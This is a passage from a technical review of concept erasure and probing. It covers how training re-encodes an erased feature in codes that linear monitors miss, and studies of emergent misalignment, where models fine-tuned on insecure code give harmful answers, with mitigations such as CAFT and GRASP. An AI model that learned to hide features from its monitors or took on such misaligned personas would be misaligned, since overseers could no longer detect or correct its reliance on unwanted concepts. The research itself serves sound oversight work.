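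The association between collapsed lungs and chest tubes in the X-ray dataset is much stronger (β about 0.77). All values below are AUROCs on new patients, using embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

| Reader | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attacker with the diagnosis, scored within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
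| The same, using logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Linear detector of collapsed lungs | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural detector of collapsed lungs | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attacker could still identify chest tubes within each diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. An auditor who only compared the attacker's AUROC without the diagnosis (0.804) to that of the diagnosis alone (0.886) would miss this leak and conclude that the embeddings revealed nothing extra. The same audit would rank TC-LEACE as less private than LEACE, because TC-LEACE is designed to keep what the diagnosis reveals about tubes, even though the two erasers leaked almost equally within each diagnosis.

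LEACE lowered the linear detector's AUROC by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042. The neural detector's AUROC fell little with either eraser, so LEACE mostly harmed honest users with linear models and did much less to stop attackers with nonlinear ones. After LEACE, the linear detector was also worse at recognizing collapsed lungs in patients with a tube than in those without one.

Some of the logistic attacker's success came from sampling error. Only about 100 of the images used to fit each eraser showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which is very few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the same embeddings they released, logistic regression reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, but only 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The theorem predicts the linear leak that remains after LEACE.

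TC-LEACE helped less on CelebA, where most associations are weak. Among the third of pairs with the strongest association, it removed about two thirds of the linear performance loss that came from comparing cases in different z groups. Among the weakest third, that loss was slightly larger under TC-LEACE than under LEACE. The benefit across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. They also showed that a designer can estimate this loss under LEACE before erasing anything. Their formula, applied to the original embeddings, explained 92% to 96% of its variation between pairs.

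One existing defense made z easier to recover. It uses each patient's true z to subtract the average embedding of that patient's group. Suppose a representation is just the label, which is 1 for 80% of patients with z = 1 and 20% of patients with z = 0, and 0 for the rest. Subtracting the group averages turns a label of 1 into 0.2 when z = 1 and 0.8 when z = 0, and turns a label of 0 into −0.8 when z = 1 and −0.2 when z = 0. All four values differ, so anyone can now read z from a representation that previously revealed only y. On the X-rays, this defense raised a neural attacker's AUROC within each diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 over unprocessed embeddings.

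### Erasers for nonlinear readers

If the erased representation were independent of z, a reader who saw only that representation could do no better than guess z. In the product example, keeping a and discarding b achieves this independence. A method that uses only the means of h cannot find this solution, so researchers have turned to criteria that compare whole distributions.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keep the eraser linear but choose it with a nonlinear criterion. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection onto r dimensions that makes the groups' distributions as similar as possible. For two groups it minimizes the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

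MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)].

Here u and u′ are the projected representations of two random cases from one group, and v and v′ are those of two random cases from the other. The function k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²) measures similarity and is near 1 when two points are close. MMD² compares similarity within the groups with similarity between them, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Training also penalizes matrices that are not orthogonal projections, and a final step replaces the learned matrix with the nearest orthogonal projection.

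A value of zero would guarantee independence, but a projection of the chosen size may not be able to reach it. The designer can lower r to remove more information about z, but this also removes other information. LEOPARD struggled to remove strong linear signals on its own, so it worked better when Saillenfest and Lemberger first applied an orthogonal version of LEACE. On BERT's 768-dimensional representations of biographies, this combination reduced a neural probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, against a baseline of 53.5%. It removed all but 150 dimensions, whereas LEACE removes only one for the same attribute, and accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

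The method did worse on tweets with a "race" label based on dialect. When it kept 15 dimensions, the label could still be predicted with 57.2% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two earlier erasers that use neural networks, FaRM and KRaM, did better on both measures, with 53.7% for the label and 73.9% for sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger say this is because linear projections are limited when a network encodes an attribute nonlinearly.

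Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train neural networks as erasers. They measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between nonlinear functions of two variables. In the product example, the function ab covaries with z even though a and b do not. The basic objective is to choose an eraser r that minimizes

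HSIC(r(h), z) − HSIC(r(h), y).

Without task labels, the original representation replaces y. The method alternates between two steps. It first trains a network to reduce dependence on z while preserving dependence on the other variables. It then solves an eigenvalue problem to find new features that keep useful information accessible and have no covariance with z. The next network takes these features as input.

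HSIC is zero only when the two variables are independent, provided that the similarity functions are characteristic kernels. Akbari and colleagues use this fact to criticize earlier kernel methods, which map h to nonlinear features and then erase z linearly from them. Those methods prevent a linear reader of the new features from recovering z, but not one that combines the features nonlinearly. Obliviator's guarantee applies only if HSIC reaches zero for the whole population, but training minimizes an estimate from a sample and may not find the best solution.

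In their experiments, Obliviator brought the best of several nonlinear probes close to chance on all three tasks. With the best earlier method, probe accuracy stayed 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the task and on whether the researchers had fine-tuned BERT. On biographies, Obliviator preserved more information about professions with LLaMA and DeepSeek than with BERT, and with DeepSeek and profession labels it lost little. Akbari and colleagues infer that part of the loss reflects how a particular model entangles gender with professions, rather than a link between the two in the world.

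When the label is associated with the protected input, no model can make predictions that are both independent of that input and perfectly accurate. Akbari and colleagues varied how often tweets in one dialect were happy and tweets in the other were sad, and the loss of accuracy grew with the imbalance. They attribute this to biased estimates of HSIC, but part of the loss would remain with unlimited data. If 80% of tweets in one dialect are happy and 20% in the other, predictions that are independent of dialect have to call the same share of both groups happy. When the groups are equally large, such predictions can be right at most 70% of the time, because the error rates in the two groups average at least 30% whatever share is chosen.

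*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* takes a different approach to preserving information. It trains an encoder e to produce the erased representation and a decoder to rebuild h from that representation and the true z. The objective is

E‖h − decoder(e(h), z)‖² + λ HSIC(e(h), z).

The decoder receives z separately, so the encoder can discard z without making reconstruction harder. In the product example, the encoder can output a, and the decoder recovers b by computing az.

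The main theorem assumes that h is built from z and a hidden variable U that is independent of z, and that each combination of U and z gives a different h. It also assumes perfect reconstruction and complete independence between e(h) and z. Under these assumptions, e(h) contains as much information about h as any deterministic representation that is independent of z. The paper calls this perfect nonlinear guardedness. The theorem shows that removing z need not remove any other information, but because it assumes independence, it does not show that training will remove z. A further result bounds the error in recovering U when reconstruction is imperfect, if small changes in h never correspond to large changes in U.

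A representation can preserve as much information as possible and still lose what the task needs. If h = (x, z), where x is the proxy that matches z 90% of the time, the product xz is independent of z and allows perfect reconstruction of h given z, so it satisfies the theorem. But the product shows only whether x and z agree. It is useless for predicting x, because x is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the product is.

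In simulations that violated the independence assumption, a neural probe still performed near chance as one of three hidden features became more closely associated with z. The encoder gradually lost information about that feature but kept information about the other two.

The table compares the nonlinear methods on BERT representations of biographies. "Gender" and "profession" give the accuracy of probes trained after erasure.

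| Eraser | Gender | Profession | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |
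| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |

The conditional autoencoder kept the most information about professions at this level of leakage, although its own developers made the comparison. They report similar advantages over Obliviator on three other language models. On LLaMA, however, accuracy was about 81% for professions and 63% for gender, and the gender result is well above chance.

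These gender accuracies measure only what particular probes recovered, and a better probe might recover more. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that gender accuracy after KRaM was about 3 points above their baseline. Akbari and colleagues tried several probes and reported the most successful. On BERT representations of biographies, they found accuracy at least 8 points above chance for every earlier method they compared, including KRaM. The probes may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups may also have trained the erasers differently.

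## How training restores a feature that was projected out

The network's own training can change the representation that the eraser leaves, which a separate reader cannot do. If a designer projects out z and then keeps training the layers below the projection, gradient descent often writes z back along a different direction. Fel and colleagues call this re-encoding. It happens only because using z would still lower the task loss, and involves no intent to conceal.

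### A two-layer linear model

Fel and colleagues work out the mechanism in a network with two linear layers. The first computes h = Wx + kz, where the vector k contains the weights on z. Once the network has learned to use both x and z, the designer projects out the direction of k. The second layer then computes the score f = w·Ph, where P is the projection and w contains the output weights. The designer could hold k at zero instead here, but the network represents cases where z is spread through an image or text.

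Let δ = f − y be the error on one example, and let training minimize half the mean squared error. The only part of the score that depends on k is (k·Pw)z, so the derivative of the loss with respect to k is E[δz]Pw. Gradient descent moves k the opposite way, at the rate

dk/dt = −E[δz] Pw.

Neither factor, Pw nor E[δz], is zero after the projection. Pw is the part of the output weights that remains, and the score depends on the permitted inputs through it. E[δz] was zero before the projection because the errors of the best linear predictor are uncorrelated with its inputs. The projection removes the term βz from the score, where β is the weight on z in that predictor. If z has variance 1 and is independent of x, E[δz] becomes −β. As a result, k immediately starts growing along Pw, and the weight on z in the score rises at an initial rate of β‖Pw‖².

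This rate does not depend on how much information about z remains after the projection, so a more exact erasure does not delay the feature's return. The original encoding remains in k, because Pw has no component along the erased direction and gradient descent therefore never changes k in that direction. Growth slows as the score recovers its dependence on z, and stops when the error no longer correlates with z.

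Suppose y = x + z, where x and z are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let h = (x, z) and w = (1, 1). Projecting out the second coordinate leaves a score of x and an error of δ = −z, so E[δz] = −1. One gradient step of size 0.1 changes the first coordinate to x + 0.1z, and after ten steps with w fixed, it is x + 0.65z. The projection still removes the second coordinate exactly, but z now reaches the output through the first.

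The new encoding shares a direction with x, so a second erasure removes z along with three quarters of the weight on x. The covariance of (x + 0.65z, z) with z is (0.65, 1), and projecting out that direction changes the score from x + 0.65z to about 0.25x. According to Fel and colleagues, the two features slowly move apart again if training continues for long enough before the second erasure.

When a permitted input correlates with z, the network can quickly recover some of its lost performance by putting more weight on that proxy, then later shift the weight back to z. Fel and colleagues solve a simplified version in which the learning rates along each direction stay constant. For a correlation of 0.8, as with the proxy that matches z 90% of the time, their solution implies that when the weight on the proxy peaks, the network has recovered 94% of the lost performance, but its weight on z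 is only 58% of the original. With independent inputs, the same recovery would require 75% of the original weight. Fel and colleagues conclude that such interventions suit short fine-tuning runs better than pretraining. But some of the reliance on z has only moved to the proxy, which does not help a designer who wants decisions to be uncorrelated with z.

### Refitting the projection in a residual network

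In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Fel and colleagues show that when a designer projects out a direction of this stream, every earlier block receives the same error signal, because the stream carries it back unchanged. Any earlier block that has access to z can therefore write z back along the directions that later layers read. The only weights that stay frozen are the ones the last block before the projection uses to write along the erased direction.

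The researchers tested this in a small network with six permitted inputs and the protected input z, all independent and normally distributed. The label is binary, and its log-odds are a weighted sum of the seven inputs, with a weight of 2 on z. The stream has 32 numbers. The network has one block of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, before the projection, then another block after it and a linear output layer. For each of five random seeds, the researchers trained the network for 10,000 steps, projected out the direction of the stream's covariance with z, and then trained all the weights for another 6,000 steps. The best achievable accuracy is 0.792 with z and 0.608 without it.

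When the researchers projected out a different direction, the weight vector of a least-squares probe, another linear probe could still read z perfectly and accuracy stayed at 0.79, so the network had nothing to rebuild.

With the covariance direction projected out and then held fixed, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of z. By step 100, a linear probe predicted z from the projected stream with an R² of 1.00. The network's accuracy returned to the best achievable with z. A fresh erasure removed the new encoding, but it also removed some of the permitted features, as in the two-coordinate example. During the first 1,000 steps, accuracy just after a fresh erasure was between 0.42 and 0.56, below the 0.608 achievable without z. Over the last 2,000 steps, this accuracy rose to between 0.57 and 0.60.

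To keep up with the encoding as it moved, the researchers refitted the projection every 20 steps. At first the network rebuilt a linear encoding within each interval, and through step 500 a linear probe reached an average R² of 0.89 to 0.98 just before each refit. For the first few hundred steps, accuracy just after each refit stayed near the level available without z.

Between steps 600 and 800, in every seed, accuracy just after a fresh erasure rose to within 0.01 of the best achievable with z. It stayed there, at 0.788 to 0.790 over the last 2,000 steps. The linear probe's R² just before a refit fell to between 0.12 and 0.27, but a small neural network probe could still predict z with an R² of 0.95 to 0.96. The trained network was using z about as well as before, through an encoding that linear probes mostly failed to detect and linear erasure did not remove.

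Each refit also removes the rebuilt encoding of z, which makes the error correlate with z again, and this correlation causes training to restore the encoding.

It is unclear how often a designer must refit to produce this result. Fel and colleagues varied the interval in a similar experiment with a single seed, where the best accuracy was 0.806 with z and 0.652 without it. Intervals of 10 steps or fewer produced the nonlinear encoding, with a linear R² of at most 0.014. Intervals of 20 steps or more left a linear encoding that a probe could read, and a fresh erasure lowered accuracy to about 0.50. An interval of 20 steps therefore led to opposite outcomes in the two experiments.

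### How a ReLU unit produces a product code

The nonlinear encoding is a product code, and even a single ReLU unit contains one. Suppose the unit computes ReLU(a + z), where a is a permitted feature equal to 2 or −2, z is 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| a | z | ReLU(a + z) | After subtracting z/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
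| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The unit's output has a covariance of 0.5 with z, and subtracting z/2 reduces this to zero. The projection has the same effect in the full network. The value in the last column, u, averages 1 for both values of z, so no linear predictor can detect z from it. But changing z from −1 to 1 raises u by 1 when a = 2 and lowers it by 1 when a = −2. A later layer that also receives a can undo this change of sign, because z = 2|u − a/4 − 1| − 1 and a network can compute an absolute value with two ReLU units.

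For any values of a and z, the part of the unit's output that carries the sign of z after this subtraction is

az / (2 max(|a|, |z|)),

which always has the same sign as the product az. Fel and colleagues prove that combining many units with suitable weights smooths out the maximum. The resulting code is approximately z times a weighted sum of the permitted inputs, divided by the length of the whole input vector. A fit of this form explained 92% to 94% of the variance in the nonlinear encoding that their trained networks used.

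Refitting strengthens the product code, from 8–9% of the representation's typical size to 27–29%, and trains the block above to use it. The code exists before refitting because any ReLU layer that mixes z with permitted features contains one. In an untrained network with the covariance direction erased, a neural probe could predict z with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95.

A product code takes longer to build than a linear encoding takes to rebuild. Strengthening the product barely lowers the loss until later layers can read it, and learning to read it helps little while the product is weak. A linear encoding avoids this problem because the network already reads the direction Pw. If the designer leaves the projection fixed, the linear encoding returns first and makes the product code unnecessary. In that condition, the product code shrank to 5–6% of the representation's size. Frequent refitting keeps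 deleting the linear encoding but leaves the product code intact, so the product code eventually becomes the main encoding.

Fel and colleagues tested whether a network needs nonlinear layers above the projection to use the product code. They removed the upper block, so that a linear output layer read the projected stream directly, and again refitted the projection every 20 steps. After about 600 steps, accuracy was at chance (0.50 to 0.51) and the output was almost constant. The network kept rebuilding a linear encoding of z along the direction that carried the permitted inputs, so each refit also erased more of those inputs. The product code could not restore the lost accuracy, because the score from a linear output has zero covariance with z after every erasure.

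In the single-seed version of this control, a neural probe could still predict z from the stream with an R² of 0.93 while task accuracy was 0.50, so the network encoded z but could not use it for the task. Placing a linear eraser directly before a linear output therefore blocks the nonlinear route, but repeatedly refitting the eraser may make the model useless.

### Telling disuse from hidden use

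A low score from a linear probe can mean that the network has stopped using z or that it is using a code the probe cannot read. Fel and colleagues propose a behavioral test to distinguish the two. The auditor fits a new eraser to the current network, applies it, and measures accuracy before any further training, then compares the result with the best accuracy a model could achieve without z. The main outcomes for the five-seed residual network are below.

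| Accuracy before the fresh erasure | Accuracy just after it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.61 | About 0.61 | The network does not use z |
| About 0.79 | 0.61 or lower | The network uses z through a linear encoding, which the erasure removes |
| About 0.79 | About 0.79 | The network uses z through a code that the erasure misses |

The second row describes the network with a fixed projection, and the third describes it with the refitted projection after step 800. An accuracy well below 0.61 indicates that the erasure has damaged permitted features. That damage can make the test misleading, because a network that has lost permitted information but still uses z in some hidden way could also score about 0.61.

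The auditor also needs to know the best accuracy achievable without z. Fel and colleagues could compute it because they had generated the data. Otherwise, an auditor might estimate it by training a comparison model on inputs without z, but if that model is poor, the estimate will be too low. The test also loses power when the permitted inputs predict z well, because the best accuracies with and without z are then close. An auditor who can change z while keeping everything else fixed can avoid these problems by testing functional invariance directly.

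### Birds and their backgrounds

Fel and colleagues looked for the same effects in image classifiers, using a version of the Waterbirds dataset. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the protected feature is the background, which shows land or water. All 2,066 training images showed landbirds on land or waterbirds on water, so the bird and the background predicted the label equally well. The test set showed 256 other birds on both backgrounds. The researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

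This measure is necessary because accuracy on images like the training set doesn't show which feature a classifier relies on. The classifier could label all of them correctly using either the bird or the background.

The classifier used DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, followed by a small readout network. The researchers found the background's direction by placing each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaging the differences between the paired representations. With every layer trainable, ordinary training reached only 51.6% worst-group accuracy.

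In one experiment, a penalty discouraged reliance on the original background direction, which was kept fixed throughout training. Worst-group accuracy rose, but the direction that best described the difference between backgrounds moved away from the original one, whereas it barely moved without the penalty. The readout had become insensitive to the original direction, but the encoder (the layers below the penalty) represented the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect.

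Recomputing the direction helped if the researchers did it often enough. With updates every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With updates every 5,000 steps, the readout's reliance on the background grew back between updates. The right interval depends on the learning rate and on how much using the background would still reduce the training loss, so a designer cannot reuse one model's interval for another.

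They also applied LEACE in the middle of DINOv2, after the ninth block, while training the whole network. A probe along the original direction then predicted the background with an AUROC of 0.44, and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. LEACE had equalized the average representations of the two backgrounds, but the shapes of their distributions still differed. Within two more blocks, linear probes could predict the background again.

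This result matches the one from the residual network, but it does not show that training moved the background into a nonlinear code. He et al. found that nonlinear attackers could defeat LEACE even on embeddings from vision models that nobody had trained against the eraser. The researchers say that the Waterbirds result identifies information in the covariances, not the exact code from the small model. To show that training had strengthened the code, they would have to compare the network before and after training under the eraser and show that later blocks had learned to use the code.

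At the last layer, LEACE was refitted at every training step, and the representation was examined just before erasure. In ResNet-50, an older vision network, the background's direction gained a new component, which grew larger than the original one within 20 steps. The direction's cosine similarity with the one that separates the two kinds of bird rose from 0.14 to 0.44, and in DINOv2 from 0.04 to 0.39. Successive erasures therefore overlapped more with the feature the classifier was supposed to use.

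A nonlinear probe beat the linear probe by at most 0.004 AUROC at this layer. Fel and colleagues take this as a sign that no product code formed, and attribute it to a linear readout. The evidence is weak because a linear probe already scored above 0.96 before the erasure, so a nonlinear probe could not have scored much higher.

### Penalties on reliance

An attribution penalty discourages a network from relying on a direction without removing that direction from its representation. If s(h) is the score that the upper layers compute and v is a unit vector along the unwanted direction, the simplest version adds

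λE[(v·∇s(h))²]

to the training loss. The quantity v·∇s(h) is the rate at which the score changes as h moves along v. For a linear score w·h + b the penalty is λ(w·v)², a soft version of the constraint w·v = 0. Another version, Gradient × Input, multiplies the rate of change by the component of h along v before squaring. A third, Shuffle, replaces that component with the one from another example and penalizes the change in the score.

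A penalty with a finite coefficient often leaves some reliance on the penalized feature, as in the earlier hiring example, where excluding z made the fit worse. On the Waterbirds training set, by contrast, a classifier can ignore the background without increasing its training loss. Fel and colleagues prove that when some classifier with the lowest possible training loss satisfies w·v = 0, any positive λ selects only classifiers with both properties. The proof assumes a linear readout and a representation that does not change during training.

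When DINOv2 was frozen, the penalties reached worst-group accuracies above 95% with a linear readout and above 94% with a nonlinear one. Orthogonal projection, LEACE and INLP did about as well. Freezing prevents DINOv2 from re-encoding the background, because gradient descent cannot change the layers that would have to do so.

When every layer was trainable and the penalty was applied to the last one, the penalties gave accuracies between 93% and 97.7%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training. At the ninth block, they gave between 85.9% (Gradient × Input) and 93.8% (Shuffle) and outperformed projection, LEACE and INLP, whose accuracies Fel and colleagues show only in a chart. These results are averaged over three seeds. The researchers recomputed the penalized direction every 100 steps, which requires paired images throughout training.

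In the frozen network, a probe along the background's original direction detected the background as well after the penalties as before, but fell nearly to chance after the erasers. In the trainable network, the simple gradient penalty at the last layer also kept the original probe's AUROC near 1. Where the probe still works, an auditor could detect the background and test separately whether it affected the decisions.

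Gradient × Input behaved differently because the network can shrink the product either by making the readout insensitive to the direction or by making the encoder stop representing the background along it. In DINOv2's last layer, the encoder removed much of the background information. The AUROC of newly fitted linear and nonlinear probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84, and that of the original probe fell to near chance. Blocking the gradient through the component of h along v could prevent this, because training could then lower the penalty only by changing the readout's sensitivity.

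All of these methods depend on choosing the right direction. In a separate test with a frozen encoder and Gradient × Input, using the difference between group averages as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while using the weights of a logistic probe gave about 80%. As with INLP, the probe's weights don't necessarily point in the same direction as the difference in averages.

A single direction may also be too few. With the encoder frozen, Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs on 1,152 chest X-rays. A chest drain appeared in every image with a collapsed lung and in no others. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Both penalizing and erasing a direction estimated from drain labels closed most of this gap. A language model then selected features that looked like drains or other irrelevant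 cues, and penalizing eight directions built from those features worked better than penalizing one. Some of these versions matched or exceeded balanced training. However, each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changed a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

### From small models to large ones

The case for linear re-encoding in large networks is fairly strong. Re-encoding requires trainable layers that still have access to z, later layers that read the remaining directions, and errors that correlate with z. The derivation for residual networks holds for any differentiable blocks that each add their output directly to the residual stream. Fel and colleagues observed new encodings in ResNet-50 and DINOv2, and report a similar drift in language models.

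How quickly the linear encoding of z returns is harder to predict. In the small network, z was independent of the other inputs and had a large effect on the label, and training had nearly converged before the projection. If z adds little to what a large network already predicts from other inputs, the error after an erasure will correlate only weakly with z and the encoding will return more slowly, though a long training run could still restore it.

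Large networks also have more places where z can reappear. An attention layer can copy z from another position in the text, and blocks after the projection can write z along the erased direction again, so a designer would have to erase it repeatedly, as in concept scrubbing. Even then, the network could combine z with several permitted features at once or distribute it across layers. Fel and colleagues say their analysis does not rule out either possibility.

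There is less evidence that large networks learn product codes under repeated erasure. The small network shows the whole process, from a weak code to one that restores task performance. The Waterbirds results show only that nonlinear information remained, and in one of the language-model experiments from the same paper, a nonlinear probe added almost nothing. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their mostly favorable results on monitoring will hold for the largest models and training runs.

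The success or failure of a refitted probe does not by itself show how a large network would respond to having z projected out. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that an accurate linear probe may be using one of many possible combinations of a rich set of nonlinear features. Such a probe can work well even when features it does not use govern the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. A linear probe can also fail on a representation that is linear in the underlying features, if the network packs many of them into too few dimensions.

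Supplying a feature appears to have the opposite effect to erasing it. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) reports that when a language model reliably receives a feature at a fixed location, gradient descent gradually eliminates redundant encodings elsewhere. The two-layer model gives a possible reason. If a network already has z, its errors do not correlate with z, so it gains nothing from a second encoding. A designer might therefore provide z in a known coordinate during training and hold that coordinate constant during use. The policy would then be independent of that coordinate, but any encoding that training had not yet eliminated could still carry z.

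## Language models trained not to use a concept

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a narrower dataset, can teach a language model more than the designer intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model to write programs with hidden security flaws. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions on unrelated subjects such as ethics and history, an effect called emergent misalignment. As in the Waterbirds experiments, the training data fit two explanations equally well. The model could learn only to write insecure code, or to act as a malicious character who writes insecure code and does other harm. The designer wants the first result, so the protected channel here is a concept in the model's own activations.

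Adding examples of good behavior on other subjects can solve this, but only if the designer already knows how the model misbehaves. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that needs no such examples.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way and collect its activations, either on the training data or on its answers to generic chat prompts. Extract candidate directions from them. One tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model differ most. Another is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large set.
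2. Read the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and select the directions that represent an unwanted concept. For the insecure-code model, some directions responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the unchanged data, projecting the selected directions out of its activations at every training step: h′ = h − VVᵀh, where the columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span those directions.
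4. Remove the projection and use the finished model normally.

The constraint is exact during training, but it does not apply to the finished model, whose later layers can use the selected directions again. The method therefore does not guarantee that the model's output is independent of the concept. It relies on fine-tuning having been unable to build new behavior on those directions.

The researchers tested CAFT for emergent misalignment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. With PCA directions, misaligned answers became 18 times rarer in Qwen and 6 times rarer in Mistral, and both models still learned to write insecure code. SAE directions helped less. To check that CAFT did not just slow learning, they trained other models on fewer insecure programs. At the same rate of insecure code, the CAFT models were much less misaligned than these models. Projecting out random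 directions, or top-ranked directions chosen without interpreting them, also worked less well.

In the other two tasks, a spurious correlation held in every training example, and the researchers reversed it in the test. One task asked for the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but the training data also linked gender to profession. The other showed two multiple-choice questions, on topics such as sports or grammar, and the model had to learn to ignore one of them. Models given ordinary fine-tuning learned the wrong rule in the pronoun task and in most versions of the two-question task. CAFT raised test accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and SAE directions worked better than PCA directions on these tasks. CAFT failed on a version that paired a question about subject-verb agreement with one about pronouns, because the researchers could not find separate directions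 for the two similar concepts.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) replaces the reading step with an experiment. It adds each candidate direction to the original model's activations to see whether misalignment rises, and subtracts it from the misaligned model's activations to see whether misalignment falls. Only directions that pass both tests are considered for blocking. This gives better evidence that a direction affects behavior but, unlike CAFT, requires prompts that reveal the misbehavior.

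Casademunt's team warns that the selected subspace may be "leaky", meaning that the model learns to use the concept despite the projection. The model could do this by re-encoding the concept. Even a projection with no leaks rules out only the selected concepts, so the model could still learn a different unwanted rule.

### Lost activations or lost gradients

During training, a projection removes the activations' component along V, so later layers don't receive it. The gradient passes back through the same projection, so earlier layers don't receive an error signal along V.

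The researchers separated these effects with two variants of CAFT, using the PCA directions. One variant subtracted the component from the activations but treated it as a constant when computing gradients, so the error signal still reached earlier layers. This worked almost as well as CAFT on one of the two models but did not reduce misalignment at all on the other. For that second model, they left the activations alone and projected only the gradients, which recovered most of CAFT's effect. They do not know why a different effect dominates in each model.

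*Persona Vectors* proposes that CAFT works as a form of steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait such as sycophancy. In preventative steering, the designer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training and stops adding it afterwards. Since the added vector already supplies the trait, the training loss does little to push the weights towards learning it.

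Setting a component to zero can have the same effect. Suppose the original model's activations have an average component of −3 along a misaligned direction, and ordinary fine-tuning would raise it to 0. The projection sets it to 0 from the first step, which moves the activations 3 units toward misalignment. The model can then fit the insecure code without changing along that direction, and when the designer removes the projection, the component returns to about −3.

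The CAFT researchers replied that fixing the component at any constant would stop the direction from affecting the output, and that their choice of zero was arbitrary. But they agree that the constant can change what the model needs to learn. A designer could check for steering by applying the projection to the original model without training it. If the model's answers become more misaligned, the projection pushes it toward misalignment. Fixing the component at its average value would remove most of that push.

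*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes experiments in which Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on medical data that induce misalignment. Steering the model away from a misaligned persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. Steering it by the same amount along a random direction lowered misalignment, as did projecting out the persona direction. If the projection had worked by moving activations away from the persona, it should have raised misalignment too. This is some evidence that either the projection moved activations toward the persona, as the steering explanation predicts, or the blocked gradients mattered more than the shift. The steering result comes from a single training run per condition.

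The same researchers found smaller benefits from projection than the CAFT paper did. In a fine-tune with low-rank weight updates only, projecting out the persona direction reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while projecting out a random direction reduced it to 4.4%. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, misalignment fell from 21.4% to 9.8%.

### Blocking new reliance in the weights

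Projecting a concept out of a model's activations also prevents the model from using it for legitimate purposes. For example, a model may need the concept of malicious intent to write secure code. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that leaves the concept in place and prevents the model from learning to rely on it more during fine-tuning.

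They attribute emergent misalignment to how the dataset was made. Betley's team generated the insecure programs by asking a language model to write as a malicious actor hiding the flaws, so every example reflects the same persona as well as the task. When the team presented the same kind of code as teaching material, emergent misalignment did not appear.

The method, called GRASP, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weight matrices W unchanged and learns a small update ΔW to add to each. It first fine-tunes the model normally. For each matrix, it then finds the pair of unit vectors u and v that captures the largest part of the update, known as the top singular vectors. The update reads its input mainly along v and writes its output mainly along u. GRASP discards this first fine-tune, starts again from the original model, and changes every weight gradient g to

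g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ.

The aim is to keep uᵀWv at its original value throughout training. Like the zero weight on z, this is a linear constraint on the weights, but it preserves what the model already does along this pair of directions. It doesn't require labeled examples of the unwanted concept.

GRASP's constraint is narrow. If ΔW is [[3, 0], [0, 1]], for example, then u and v are both (1, 0), and GRASP freezes only the top-left weight, which connects the first input to the first output. Training can still change the weight from the first input to the second output or from the second input to the first output, so the persona could return through either one.

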